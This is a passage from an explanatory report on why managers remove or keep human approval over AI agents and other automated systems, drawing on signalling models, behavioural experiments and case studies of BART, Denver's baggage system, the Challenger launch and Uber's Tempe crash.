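The difference may arise because investors can easily compare a fund manager with dozens of others, whereas a chief executive has few close equivalents. A manager in charge of an AI agent could be in either position. Letting the agent issue refunds without human approval is a risk no one else is taking if every rival still requires that approval, but keeping the requirement is the unusual choice if most rivals have dropped it. Neither study observed motives, and younger managers may differ from older ones in other ways.

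### When a manager should launch, and when a manager will

Shahanaghi (2024), in *Investment Timing and Reputation*, studies the timing of a single decision that the manager cannot reverse. The model has these parts:

1. A project is either profitable or unprofitable. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the chance that it is profitable, called the prior.
2. The manager is either able or unable, and is the only one who knows which.
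3. In each period before a deadline, an able manager privately receives some evidence about the project. An unable manager receives none.
4. In each period, the manager either invests or waits.
5. At the end, the audience learns whether the project was profitable, even if the manager never invested. It uses this, and the date of any investment, to estimate the chance that the manager is able.

In the basic version, the manager wants only to make that final estimate as high as possible.

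Suppose there is only one period. Unable managers cannot all wait, because then only able managers would invest, and any unable manager could pass for able by investing. They cannot all invest either, because then waiting would prove ability. So they must sometimes invest and sometimes wait. They will do this only if both choices give them the same expected reputation. An unable manager has no evidence and still believes the prior, so investing and waiting must be equally good for anyone whose belief equals the prior, including an able manager. An able manager whose evidence raises that belief even slightly above the prior will invest.

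For example, a bank is considering whether to let an AI system approve loans with no human reviewer. If the system is good enough, the bank will gain $1 million, and if not, it will lose $4 million. The expected gain and loss are equal when

p × $1 million = (1 − p) × $4 million, so p = 80%,

where p is the chance that the system is good enough. A manager who cares about profit should therefore launch only if that chance is above 80%. If the prior is 20%, a manager who cares only about reputation will launch at anything above 20%. The size of the possible loss makes no difference to this manager.

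The refund agent has a similar threshold. If its error rate is 0.1%, dropping the approval step loses 2.5 times as much as it would save if the rate were 0.03%. Managers who care about cost should therefore be about 71% sure that the rate is 0.03% before they drop the step.

A simplified version of the loan example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose half of all managers are able, and that each able manager has a test that a good system passes 80% of the time and a bad system passes 30% of the time. A pass raises the manager's belief from 20% to 40%. For launching and waiting to be equally attractive to unable managers, they must launch about 40% of the time. The audience's estimates of the chance that a manager is able are then:

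| Manager's decision | System was good enough | System was not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the reviewer | 67% | 43% |
| Kept the reviewer | 25% | 54% |

After a pass, removing the reviewer gives the manager an expected reputation of 0.4 × 67% + 0.6 × 43%, or about 53%. Keeping the reviewer gives about 42%. The manager gains 11 percentage points by launching, although the bank can expect to lose $2 million. The audience's judgment is reasonable, because able managers sometimes launch a bad system after a misleading test but seldom hold back a good one, and the audience knows this.

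When there are several periods, an able manager has a reason to wait, because more evidence is coming. The threshold therefore stays above the prior until the deadline, when it drops to the prior. So a deadline can lower the standard of evidence even for a manager who has been patient until then.

Speed also affects reputation. Investing early helps a manager who turns out to be right and hurts one who turns out to be wrong. Unable managers must still be indifferent between acting now and acting one period later, which with a prior of 20% requires

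0.2 × (gain from being early and right) = 0.8 × (loss from being early and wrong).

The gain is therefore four times the loss. Shahanaghi's printed formula inverts this ratio, but the paper's indifference condition and discussion both support the version given here. When people expect a project to fail, a manager who backs it early can gain a lot by being right and loses relatively little by being wrong.

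### Haste or delay

Most managers care about profit as well as reputation. Shahanaghi adds profit to the model and finds that concern for reputation can then cause either haste or delay, depending on the project.

Haste occurs when the possible loss is large. Suppose the manager in the loan example bears all the bank's gains and losses, and being recognised as able is worth another $500,000. An unable manager, who sees a 20% chance that the system will work, would expect to lose $3 million on the launch and gain at most $500,000 in reputation, and so would never remove the reviewer. The audience will therefore conclude that anyone who does remove the reviewer is able, even if the system fails. Because able managers gain the $500,000 whether or not the system works, they need to be only 70% sure that it will, rather than the 80% that profit alone would require.

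Able managers delay when the project looks good from the start. If the prior is 90%, removing the reviewer gains an expected $500,000, and an unable manager who cares enough about profit will do it at once. Holding back then suggests private knowledge, so able managers demand more evidence than profit requires. In the one-period version where managers care only about reputation, the threshold would be 90%, so a manager who was 85% sure would keep the reviewer even though removal would be worth $250,000 to the bank.

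A leader may deploy an AI system too early when it is unproven and its failure would have very serious consequences for the people launching it, as with a car with no safety driver or an agent with authority over large, irreversible payments. A leader may wait too long when the system is ordinary and has a good record, in a business where most people would automate without much thought. Both errors can occur with the same type of system at different times. The first company to let an agent issue refunds on its own may do so too early in order to impress, while a company that considers it after hundreds of others have succeeded may hesitate for too long.

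Shahanaghi's account of haste depends on the loss hurting the manager. If the manager of the loan system bore only a tenth of the bank's gains and losses, an unable manager would expect to lose $300,000 on a launch and might gain up to $500,000 in reputation. Unable managers would start launching too, so a launch would no longer prove ability. As the manager's share of the loss shrinks, the situation approaches the reputation-only version, in which a belief just above 20% is enough. So managers have the least reason to be careful when customers or borrowers suffer most of the harm.

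Shahanaghi acknowledges that two of the model's assumptions are strong. The first is that managers care only about their reputation once the truth is out. But a founder who has to raise money next month cares about what investors believe at that point. The second is that the audience learns the truth even when the manager does not invest. But if a bank keeps its human reviewers, outsiders may never find out whether the AI system would have been safe without them. Managers would then get less credit for rightly holding back and less blame for being too cautious.

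AI systems can also fail in ways that take a long time to show. In the refund example, a $10 million error might happen only once in 28 years, and by then the manager who dropped the approval step would probably have been promoted several times. Shahanaghi's investment is final, whereas companies can restore a human check. But they cannot undo harm that has already happened or take back a public announcement.

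Shahanaghi's paper is purely theoretical, but there is experimental evidence that people take on too much to look capable. In *Why Genius Leads to Adversity* (Katok and Siemsen, 2011), some of the 192 participants chose between an easy and a difficult task, and others decided how much to pay them based on how capable they seemed. Each task was just a probability of success, which was higher for participants the experimenters had labelled highly capable. Participants tended to choose harder tasks to improve their reputation, which made them less productive.

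Hard tasks can attract less capable people because failing at one reveals little about their ability. Suppose capable managers succeed at an easy task 95% of the time and at a hard task 30% of the time, while less capable managers succeed 70% and 10% of the time. If half of all managers are capable, a manager who fails at the easy task has a 14% chance of being capable, compared with 44% for one who fails at the hard task. Averaged over success and failure, an audience that sees the result would give a less capable manager about a 45% chance of being capable after the easy task and 47% after the hard one. The hard task is therefore the better choice for this manager, despite a 90% chance of failure, as long as the audience does not know that an easier task was available.

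By the same reasoning, a manager who is not confident they can run a supervised AI agent well might prefer to attempt a fully autonomous one. Katok and Siemsen found that paying participants for success made the less capable ones less likely to choose hard tasks, but did not change the choices of the highly capable ones. Their model suggests that a technically expert board would be harder to impress this way, because it knows what the alternatives were.

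### What observers actually reward

In these models, the audience reasons carefully about what an action reveals, but real observers may simply like people who persist. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested this in three experiments in *Staying the Course*. They recruited 3,888 people and excluded those who had misunderstood the task, which left 2,620.

The first study used the radar plane story, this time about a chief executive. Participants who read that the executive finished the plane rated the executive's integrity and benevolence about 0.4 standard deviations higher than those who read that the executive stopped the project. They rated ability only 0.18 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

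In the second experiment, participants could send some of a small cash bonus to a partner who had either finished the plane or stopped. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the partner could return part of it. Dorison and colleagues found that participants sent an average of 60% of their money to partners who had finished the plane and 47% to those who had stopped. The partners were fictitious, and the experimenters assigned the partners' choices at random, so the choice itself must have caused the difference.

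The third experiment tested whether people who escalated deserved this trust. Participants decided whether to finish the plane and then what share of any money they would return. Those who escalated returned 35% on average, compared with 31% for the others. Because participants chose for themselves whether to escalate, the result shows only that people who escalate tend to return more. It does not show that persuading someone to escalate would make them more trustworthy.

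If people escalate to impress others, they should do it more when others are watching. In the third experiment, some participants knew that their partner would see their decision about the plane and that it might affect how much money they received, while others knew that their decision would stay hidden. Being watched made no detectable difference. The result from the first 803 recruits was imprecise, so Dorison and colleagues recruited almost 2,000 more, and the result did not change.

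This counts against the simple account that people escalate because they calculate that it will look good. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so fully that they follow them even in private. That is possible, but it makes the role of reputation much harder to test, because people would then behave the same way with or without an audience. The experiment was also a weak test of career concerns, because an anonymous partner with a few cents to send has much less influence over a person than a board of directors does. The data are still compatible with a modest effect, in which being observed raises the odds of escalating by up to about 30%.

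Umphres found a much larger effect on perceived competence. In one experiment, 390 people read about a chief executive deciding whether to spend $1 million on the radar plane. When the company had already spent $10 million, participants rated an executive who continued as more competent than one who stopped, by 0.80 standard deviations. When it had spent nothing, they rated an executive who invested as less competent than one who declined. The pattern was the same for a state governor deciding whether to finish a $40 billion infrastructure project.

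In another experiment, 925 participants each divided $0.20 between themselves and the supposed decision maker as a reward for performance. When the past investment was large, they gave 26% more to decision makers who continued than to those who did not. A repeat of that comparison, with 622 people, found a 20% difference. Statistical analysis linked the rewards to perceived competence but not to perceived warmth.

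Umphres found a strong effect on competence, but the similar experiment with Dorison and Lerner found a weak one on ability, and it is not clear why. The questions differed, and one measured ability as a reason for trust. The findings on integrity and money are more consistent than those on competence.

The decision makers in Umphres's reward experiment took over only after the company had made its first investment, so they had no poor choice of their own to hide. The 1989 model therefore cannot explain why observers rewarded them for continuing. Observers may have approved of continuing because they would have done the same. Or they may have learned from experience that consistent people tend to be capable. In an experiment reported in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, Falk and Zimmermann (2017) found that consistency was associated with skill, that others valued it, and that people acted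 more consistently as a result.

An organisation could therefore escalate even if its manager is rational, because of the people who judge that manager. If a board thinks that restoring human approval would waste the $3 million it has spent on an AI agent, a manager who restores it will lose standing with the board. Teaching managers about sunk costs might not change this, since participants in Umphres's experiment who had already learned about them were no less likely to favour continuing.

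### When autonomy is a costly signal

Dropping the approval step is a believable signal only if a company with a bad agent would find it too expensive to do the same. In the refund example, dropping it saves a company $8,000 a month if its agent has an error rate of 0.03%, and costs $20,000 a month if the rate is 0.1%. Suppose looking ready brings in an extra $15,000 a month in profit from new customers. A company with the better agent will drop the step, but a company with the worse one would still lose $5,000 a month by doing so. Customers can then infer that a company that has dropped the step has the better agent. A press release costs both companies the same, so both will issue one, and customers can't use it to tell which agent is better.

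Removing the reviewers no longer shows which company is ready if the reward for looking ready is too large. If that reward were $30,000 a month, both companies would remove their reviewers. Rewards can easily get that large when investors are paying high prices for any company that seems to have working AI.

The signal also stops being informative if other people pay for the mistakes. Suppose customers bear half the cost of every harmful error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the company with the bad agent pays $25,000 a month for errors without review. With review, it also pays $25,000, of which $20,000 goes to the reviewers and $5,000 covers the errors they miss. The company can then drop the approval step at no extra cost, so dropping it no longer distinguishes a company with a good agent from one with a bad agent.

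Finally, outsiders must be able to see that the human supervisors have gone. Otherwise, a company can claim to have removed people who are still doing the work. Presto Automation sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, the company told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its product eliminated human order taking. But the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a person to enter every order, which workers in countries including the Philippines and India did from text on a screen.

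Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but this figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one of its executives objected internally that investors did not know the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The risk of regulatory action gives companies some reason to be honest, but Presto had already raised money from investors before the SEC acted.

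Presto later removed its remote workers. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* describes a version called Pure AI, which takes orders alone and can pass a difficult one to restaurant staff. Gee Lefevre, the interim chief executive, argued that the remote workers had stepped in too often and had kept the system from learning from unusual orders. Presto warned restaurants that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first. Lefevre said it had since become significantly more efficient than the supervised version but declined to give figures.

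This was a more costly signal than the filings, because a customer who gets the wrong food notices immediately, and restaurants can cancel their contracts. But it was still not very strong evidence of quality. Presto had been criticised for relying on people and had warned that it might go out of business, so it had reasons to spend less on their wages whatever the state of its software. A company that may soon fail also has less future business to lose if its product disappoints.

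Companies and governments can make other kinds of statement costly too. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal:

- tying hands, such as a public commitment to test AI models
- sunk costs, such as large investments in testing facilities
- instalment costs, which the sender keeps paying in future, such as continued verification of an AI system
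- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover, such as investment in models that people can interpret more easily

A company could also commit in advance to change course if a test goes badly. Most of CSET's examples involve more checking. Besides taking risks to show that it is confident, a company can spend heavily to show that it is careful.

### When caution can look like quality

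Keeping a human check is usually a poor way to show that an AI agent works well. In the refund example, the check costs money for the company with the better agent and saves money for the company with the worse one. Outsiders who see reviewers still in place might reasonably conclude that the agent needs them. Shahanaghi mentions a 2011 model by Grenadier and Malenko in which investors hurry to invest because they care about how outsiders judge the project itself.

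Caution can be better evidence of a manager's judgement than pressing ahead when, as in Shahanaghi's case of delay, anyone without special knowledge would have launched. The evidence is strongest if outsiders later learn that the manager was right, for instance because rivals who removed their reviewers had to bring them back.

*Signaling Vision* (Ishida and Suen, 2024) studies when a person should give up on a project. In its model, able people sometimes learn whether a project is good, and they quit immediately if it is bad. Others never learn this, but some quit anyway to look as if they had. People who quit very early or very late can have better reputations than those who quit in between. An early exit suggests that the person saw a problem others missed, while persistence can suggest that the person is able and has looked for problems without finding any.

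In this model, continuing a project improves a leader's reputation only under certain conditions, and otherwise makes the leader look stubborn. The conditions are easiest to meet when able people would recognize a bad project sooner than a good one. A team that has searched hard for dangerous errors in an AI agent and found none can therefore gain credibility by continuing, but a team that has not looked should gain very little. In the model, people may also abandon promising projects too soon because quitting makes them look perceptive.

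Anthropic provided a prominent example of visible caution in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it had decided not to release to the public because it could attack computer systems. Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could improve their defences first. Withholding a product from most customers is costly, which makes the stated concern more believable. But announcing that a model is too capable to release also advertises the company that built it, and a commentary from Fudan University describes Anthropic's wider emphasis on safety as a way to strengthen its market position.

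## What happened when earlier automated systems opened under public deadlines?

Experiments and economic models simplify the choices leaders face in real projects, which involve contractors, regulators and years of test results. Inquiries, auditors and scholars have reconstructed much of what happened in three American projects: San Francisco's automatic trains, the baggage system at Denver's new airport, and the Space Shuttle. Each had a public timetable, and engineers or consultants gave warnings before each failure. The shuttle is a looser comparison because people flew it, and NASA, the US space agency, was deciding whether to keep launching crews on rockets with a known defect.

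### San Francisco's automatic trains

BART, the rail network around San Francisco Bay, opened in September 1972 as the most automated in the United States. Automatic equipment set each train's speed, stopped it at stations and kept it clear of the train ahead, while one employee monitored it from the cab. Voters had approved bonds for the network ten years earlier, and it opened late and over budget.

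Two of BART's engineers, Holger Hjortsvang and Max Blankenzee, told their managers about their concerns in person and in writing. According to *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, an encyclopedia article, the answer was "don't make trouble". A third engineer, Robert Bruder, monitored the contractors who were installing and testing the control equipment, and managers ignored his reports of sloppy work. In November 1971 the three took their evidence in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix raised the safety of the train control at a board meeting while the engineers remained anonymous, and the board rejected their case by a large majority.

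Managers soon worked out who had spoken to Helix. According to Hjortsvang, the general manager, B. R. Stokes, dismissed all three engineers for disloyalty on 2 March 1972. The journalist Friedlander reported this account when the engineers sued for $885,000. Hjortsvang said the approach to Helix was a last attempt to get management's attention, and that he had feared Helix would make the matter public.

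The San Francisco Examiner's *1st Day Smash Hit With Happy BART Riders* (1972) praised the smooth ride, although the reporter's train slowed and halted between stations. On 2 October, three weeks after BART opened, a train ran through Fremont, the last station on the line, and into a sandpile put there in case a train overran. Several people were hurt. *Fixing BART* (Friedlander, 1975) traces the accident to a wrong speed command caused by a crystal oscillator, the part that keeps time in an electronic circuit.

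Railway engineers traditionally make signals fail-safe, which means that a broken part stops the train. This oscillator would probably have stopped the train if it had stopped working, but instead it produced a command that the train followed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* examined the crash and recommended replacing the fail-safe concept with an organised approach to the safety of the whole system.

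Investigators also found a weakness in how BART detected trains. The rails carry a weak electrical signal, and a train's wheels short-circuit it, which marks that section of track as occupied. If the wheels make poor contact with the rails, the section can appear empty even with a train on it. Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* describes a review by the research institute Battelle, which found potentially unsafe conditions when several detection circuits failed at once.

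BART therefore kept its trains well apart. At first, employees telephoned from station to station to confirm that the track ahead was clear. Later, after a report by a panel of outside experts, BART spent about a million dollars on a backup for the automatic protection. The backup kept a section of track marked as occupied until the next section had registered the train, so the system could no longer lose track of a train. Repairs took years. In 1976, the state regulator's staff still listed 67 safety-related items that needed correction, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 87376* (1977).

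The three engineers had complained about train control and careless installation, but they may not have foreseen the accident. BART could have acted on every complaint without finding the faulty oscillator, though more thorough testing would have improved its chances.

There is less evidence of schedule pressure at BART than the sequence of events suggests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a study for Congress, found that acceptance tests come near the end of development and may suffer because of pressure to open. Transit agencies often shortened them or postponed them until passengers were already riding. But this finding was about American transit in general and does not establish that BART's managers skipped a particular test to meet a date.

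The same study suggests that agencies favoured advanced technology partly because they or their consultants believed they needed it to win public support, a motive that had little to do with the opening date. Automation was then a signal of a modern railway. The study found a clear safety benefit from automatic protection against collisions, but not from automatic driving. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the main difficulties with such automated systems to new, unproven techniques. A line between Philadelphia and New Jersey had a similar level of automation but used conventional equipment.

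BART meets three of the four conditions for escalation. It had committed money and publicly given its word, its managers and board had heard the bad news, and they could have given the trains less autonomy before the opening, as BART did afterwards. Every train already carried an employee, and the study for Congress criticised BART's designers for making too little use of that employee as a backup.

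It is uncertain why BART's managers fired the engineers. Managers who are defending a commitment may well fire people who bring bad news, but managers who sincerely think a complaint is wrong may also fire employees for taking it to the board behind their backs. BART's managers believed the design was fail-safe, which gave them an honest reason to think the engineers were mistaken. The case shows that a system was given too much autonomy after bad news, but without records of what the managers privately thought of the warnings, it doesn't prove that they were escalating their commitment.

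### Denver's baggage system

Denver planned to open a new airport in October 1993. Its automated baggage system was to carry each bag in its own computer-guided cart, along some 20 miles of track between the terminal and three concourses. GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995), a chronology by Congress's audit office, records what the city heard and what it did:

| Date | Warning | What the city did |
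|---|---|---|
| April–August 1990 | Two consultants doubted that an airport-wide automated system could be ready in time | Chose conventional carts pulled by small tractors |
| November 1991 | Airlines pointed out that the project's own schedule had the baggage system finishing in mid-1994 | Paid the builder, BAE Automated Systems, $20 million to begin |
| February 1992 | Several airlines began asking for a delay while they studied whether the system was feasible | Signed a $195.6 million contract in May |
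| May 1993 | A city engineer found that BAE had not begun the software for a key control system | Told BAE to plan for completion in October |
| August–September 1993 | City engineers expected testing to run late | Postponed the opening to March 1994 |
| February 1994 | The first large-scale test produced major failures | Postponed the opening to May |

The city had changed its mind about automation in July 1991. The aviation director at the time told GAO that he had wanted one system for the whole airport, and that baggage experts at United and American Airlines had assured him it could be ready. United, the main tenant, wanted automation to turn aircraft round in under 30 minutes.

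The late start left little more than two years. According to Calleam Consulting's *Denver International Airport Baggage Handling System* (2008), a teaching case, experts from Munich warned that their much simpler system had taken two years to build and then run day and night for six months before the airport opened. The case also reports that a demonstration of BAE's large prototype persuaded Denver's chief engineer that the design would work. That prototype did not have to supply empty carts to more than 100 pick-up points at once, which proved to be one of the hardest parts of the real system.

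*Crash and Carry*, a January 1994 article in the Denver weekly Westword, cites city documents that date the choice of automation, and of the basements to house it, back to 1988. If that is right, the director was returning to an old plan in 1991, and past commitment may have influenced his decision more than he told the auditors.

The failures were partly mechanical, but software made them worse. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) describes a sensor that could not detect a pile of jammed bags, so the system kept unloading bags onto the pile. After a jam, the computers lost track of which carts were full and loaded more bags into them. The extra bags fell onto the track and caused another jam. De Neufville (1994), in *The baggage system at Denver*, argues that new and complex systems rarely perform acceptably when they run close to capacity.

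Small tests gave a misleading picture. In January 1994, BAE held three demonstrations of the system, which was designed to move about 60,000 bags an hour. In one, 32 bags travelled a simple route, and the system lost one, which workers later found. In the others, motors burned out and the system jammed. Yet Calhoun complained that spring in *Wake-up Call* that one newspaper had reported the first trials under a headline about "no hits, no errors". Even if all 32 bags had arrived, the result would have been compatible with a loss rate as high as 9%.

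In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. Carts crashed into one another, bent the rails and threw clothes onto the floor. Time quoted a Continental Airlines official who called the spectacle "sad". In the Los Angeles Times' *Baggage Snafu May Mar Denver Airport Opening*, BAE's vice president said the test "certainly wasn't a success". According to Calleam Consulting, the city had arranged the demonstration without telling BAE first.

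The city had already seen the February failure, so the April test mainly changed what outsiders knew. Mayor Wellington Webb soon postponed the opening indefinitely, and in May the city hired a German consultancy, Logplan, to review the system. Webb still promised at first that the airport would not open until he had seen the automated system work, but in August he announced that Denver would build a conventional system beside it.

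The cost of delay probably influenced that decision more than embarrassment did. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, Keil and Montealegre doubt that Webb would have considered a short-term alternative without a visible cost of $1 million a day. GAO put the monthly deficit at $18–19 million, after subtracting what the old airport earned, and the price of the conventional system at about $51 million. On those figures, which exclude the $193 million contract for the automated system, the conventional system would pay for itself if it opened the airport just under three months sooner.

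A vice president of United, however, objected to the conventional system in the Los Angeles Times' *Denver Airport to Bypass Balky Baggage Mover*. "We have $300 million invested," he said of the airport, and United wanted a return on it. This argument against changing course appeals to a sunk cost. But United also had a reason based on future consequences, because it feared that slower baggage handling would delay its flights for years.

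Montealegre and Keil's *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000) divides Denver's retreat from full automation into four phases, in which leaders recognised the problem, re-examined their earlier choice, looked for an alternative and carried out an exit. In their MIT Sloan Management Review article, Keil and Montealegre describe how the city made the exit easier to accept. Officials blamed BAE and called the conventional system a temporary fix and a future backup, so they never had to admit that choosing full automation had been a mistake. Their desire to save face may have delayed the decision, but it also led them to present the retreat in a way they could defend.

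Denver's airport opened on 28 February 1995, 16 months late. A second report titled *Denver International Airport* (GAO, 1995) calculates that the delay added about $300 million in interest. When the airport opened, only United's concourse had automated baggage handling, mostly for departing flights, and the required capacity of each line had been cut from 65 bags a minute to 30. United abandoned what remained of the automated system in 2005.

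Denver met the first three conditions by February 1994 at the latest, since it had a contract, a failed test and an alternative that consultants had described in 1990. The evidence on motive is mixed. Keil and Montealegre treat the project as a clear case of escalation. But *What Can We Learn from the Implementation of the Automated Baggage-Handling System* (Montealegre, 1996) found no evidence that managers fully understood the size of the problem until they had to postpone the opening. The emphasis on deadlines had discouraged debate, so the people who knew most struggled to be heard. This suggests that managers misjudged the problem rather than knowingly refused to stop.

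Denver kept spending on an automated system but did not let passengers' bags depend on it before it worked. In March 1994, Webb told The Christian Science Monitor (*Opening of Denver's New Airport Delayed*) that he would not risk the city's reputation on "an inadequately tested baggage system". Concern for reputation made him more cautious here, probably because a failure after opening would have been immediate, public and clearly his responsibility.

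### The Space Shuttle and the damaged seals

NASA had promised a reusable spacecraft that would fly often and cheaply. After four test flights, it declared the shuttle operational in July 1982. President Reagan met the returning crew and said the shuttles would now offer routine access to space. The pilots had ejection seats on the test flights, but NASA disabled the seats for the fifth flight, which carried four people. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990.

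Two booster rockets lifted the shuttle. Each was a stack of segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in every joint to hold back hot gas. The original design assumed the gas would not damage the rings at all, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, tested how much of a ring could burn away before the joint leaked, and concluded that the damage was within a safe margin.

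The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that later investigated, criticized this reasoning. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion reached only a third of the depth that would cause failure. Feynman compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. Engineers had designed the beam not to crack, so the crack meant that they did not understand what was happening and had no safety margin.

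In December 1982 NASA concluded that it could not rely on the second O-ring in the shuttle's booster joints if the first one failed. It then waived its requirement for a backup so that flights could continue. In January 1985, after the coldest launch to date, engineers found that hot gas had passed the first ring in two joints. That July Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that they could lose a flight. NASA formally restricted launches because of the rings, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

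On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a night well below freezing at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching with the booster seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The NASA managers responsible for the boosters challenged them on a conference call. During a break, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company withdrew its objection. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

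The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, reported in June 1986. It described relentless pressure on NASA to fly more often and devoted a chapter to how this had strained the programme. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. But it found no outside pressure, from the White House or anyone else, to launch on that day.

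The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but found that they had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time engineers saw damage, they analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and reported this through the official reviews. The next flight came back safely, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

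In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure had become part of the culture, affecting how much proof people asked for and which problems they thought serious enough to stop a launch. She disagrees with the simpler explanation that managers saw the danger and knowingly put the timetable first.

Evidence of what people believed before the accident could help to separate the two explanations. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. If the managers believed their figure, they didn't think they were gambling. But they gave it in official settings where a higher figure would have been awkward, so private notes from before the launch would be better evidence.

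If schedule pressure caused the concessions, NASA should have accepted more damage when launches were frequent or late than when it had time to spare. It first accepted erosion in 1981 and 1982, when the shuttle still flew only a few times a year. This supports Vaughan's explanation, although the programme was already years behind schedule.

NASA's treatment of other hazards also supports her account. It delayed a flight in 1983 by about a month to replace a suspect booster nozzle, and it postponed Challenger's launch several times, including the day before the accident because of a stuck hatch handle and strong crosswinds. Managers willing to risk a crew to keep to the schedule would not have accepted these delays so readily.

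The temperature record suggests an honest but serious mistake. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and seven of those 23 had damaged seals in the joints. On the Rogers Commission's figures, damage occurred on all four flights with seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the other 19, which all had seals at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be

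(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250.

Before the Challenger launch, people compared only the flights with damage. Hot gas had passed a seal at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so the link between cold and damage was hard to see. Including the undamaged flights would have taken a few minutes and revealed the link, but even the engineers who wanted to wait did not present that comparison.

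Vaughan's account explains the night before the launch less well. The habit of treating damage as normal cannot by itself explain why Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers' new and explicit recommendation not to launch within about half an hour, with no new data. Vaughan replies that the engineers could not support their temperature limit with the kind of numbers that NASA's reviews normally required. But the burden of proof had shifted. Engineers usually had to show that a launch was safe, and several later said they had felt obliged this time to prove that it was unsafe. Schedule pressure and NASA's displeasure explain that shift better than habit does, although habit is the better explanation for why the joint was still flying in 1986.

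An experiment could test normalisation and schedule pressure separately. Some engineers would review the flights one by one, approving each before seeing the next, while others would see the whole record at once. Half of each group would also have an imminent launch date. If approving flights one by one made engineers more willing to launch even without a deadline, that would support normalisation. If a deadline made those who saw the whole record at once more willing to launch, that would support schedule pressure.

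Challenger is hard to fit to the second and fourth conditions of the four-part test. NASA had made a public commitment, and it could have waited for a warmer day or stopped flying until it had redesigned the joint. It also knew about the damage, but according to Vaughan, managers no longer regarded that damage as bad news, so they were not persisting despite bad news. Challenger would then be a case of too much risk without escalation. On the Rogers Commission's account of the night before the launch, the Thiokol executives meet the second condition, but they may have been protecting future business more than anything they had already spent or promised.

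### Comparing these systems with AI

These projects are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often a public deadline leads to harm. Large projects often have an engineer who advises delay, and nobody holds an inquiry when that engineer turns out to be wrong. Estimating the danger would require a sample that also includes projects that opened on time despite warnings and worked well.

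At BART, in Denver and at NASA, people inside the organisation or advising it had the relevant knowledge before the failure. Those who made the final decision either did not hear it or had an accepted reason to discount it. A company about to let an AI agent act alone could therefore learn a good deal by asking its own engineers what they would object to and checking whether their objections reach whoever signs the approval.

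BART also shows that a person can be present without providing a check on the system. The study for Congress found that monotony and light duties made it hard for operators of highly automated trains to stay alert. People who approve an AI agent's actions all day can become inattentive in a similar way.

Problems are easier to miss in AI agents than in these machines. A bag either reached its flight or did not, engineers could measure erosion on a rubber ring, and reporters could see clothes under Denver's tracks. It is much harder to write down in advance everything that an agent answering customers in ordinary language should and should not do, and a wrongly refused refund may look like any other refusal.

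Developers can also change an AI system overnight, so a month of good results from an agent may be weak evidence about the version that replaces it. NASA's 24 flights, by contrast, tested much the same joint. A faulty update can reach every copy of the agent at once, while the fault at Fremont affected one train.

Changes that can be made quickly can also be easier to reverse. Denver needed months of construction to return to conventional baggage handling, whereas a company can restore human approval by changing a setting if it still has the reviewers. If it has dismissed them, it would first have to hire and train people. United faced a similar need for staff in Denver. It told GAO that the conventional system would require about 600 baggage workers on top of the 1,100 United already employed.

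## How do public demonstrations change safety decisions?

A demonstration shows a system to people whose opinion matters to its makers, such as a chief executive, investors or reporters. In a self-driving car, these people will notice a jerky ride or a needless stop, but they will probably not see a dangerous fault in only a few rides. Makers who adjust a system to please them may therefore make it less safe. Employees alleged that this happened in Uber's self-driving programme. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

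### What investigators established about the Tempe crash

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and it was travelling at about 44 mph with a paid operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

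| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
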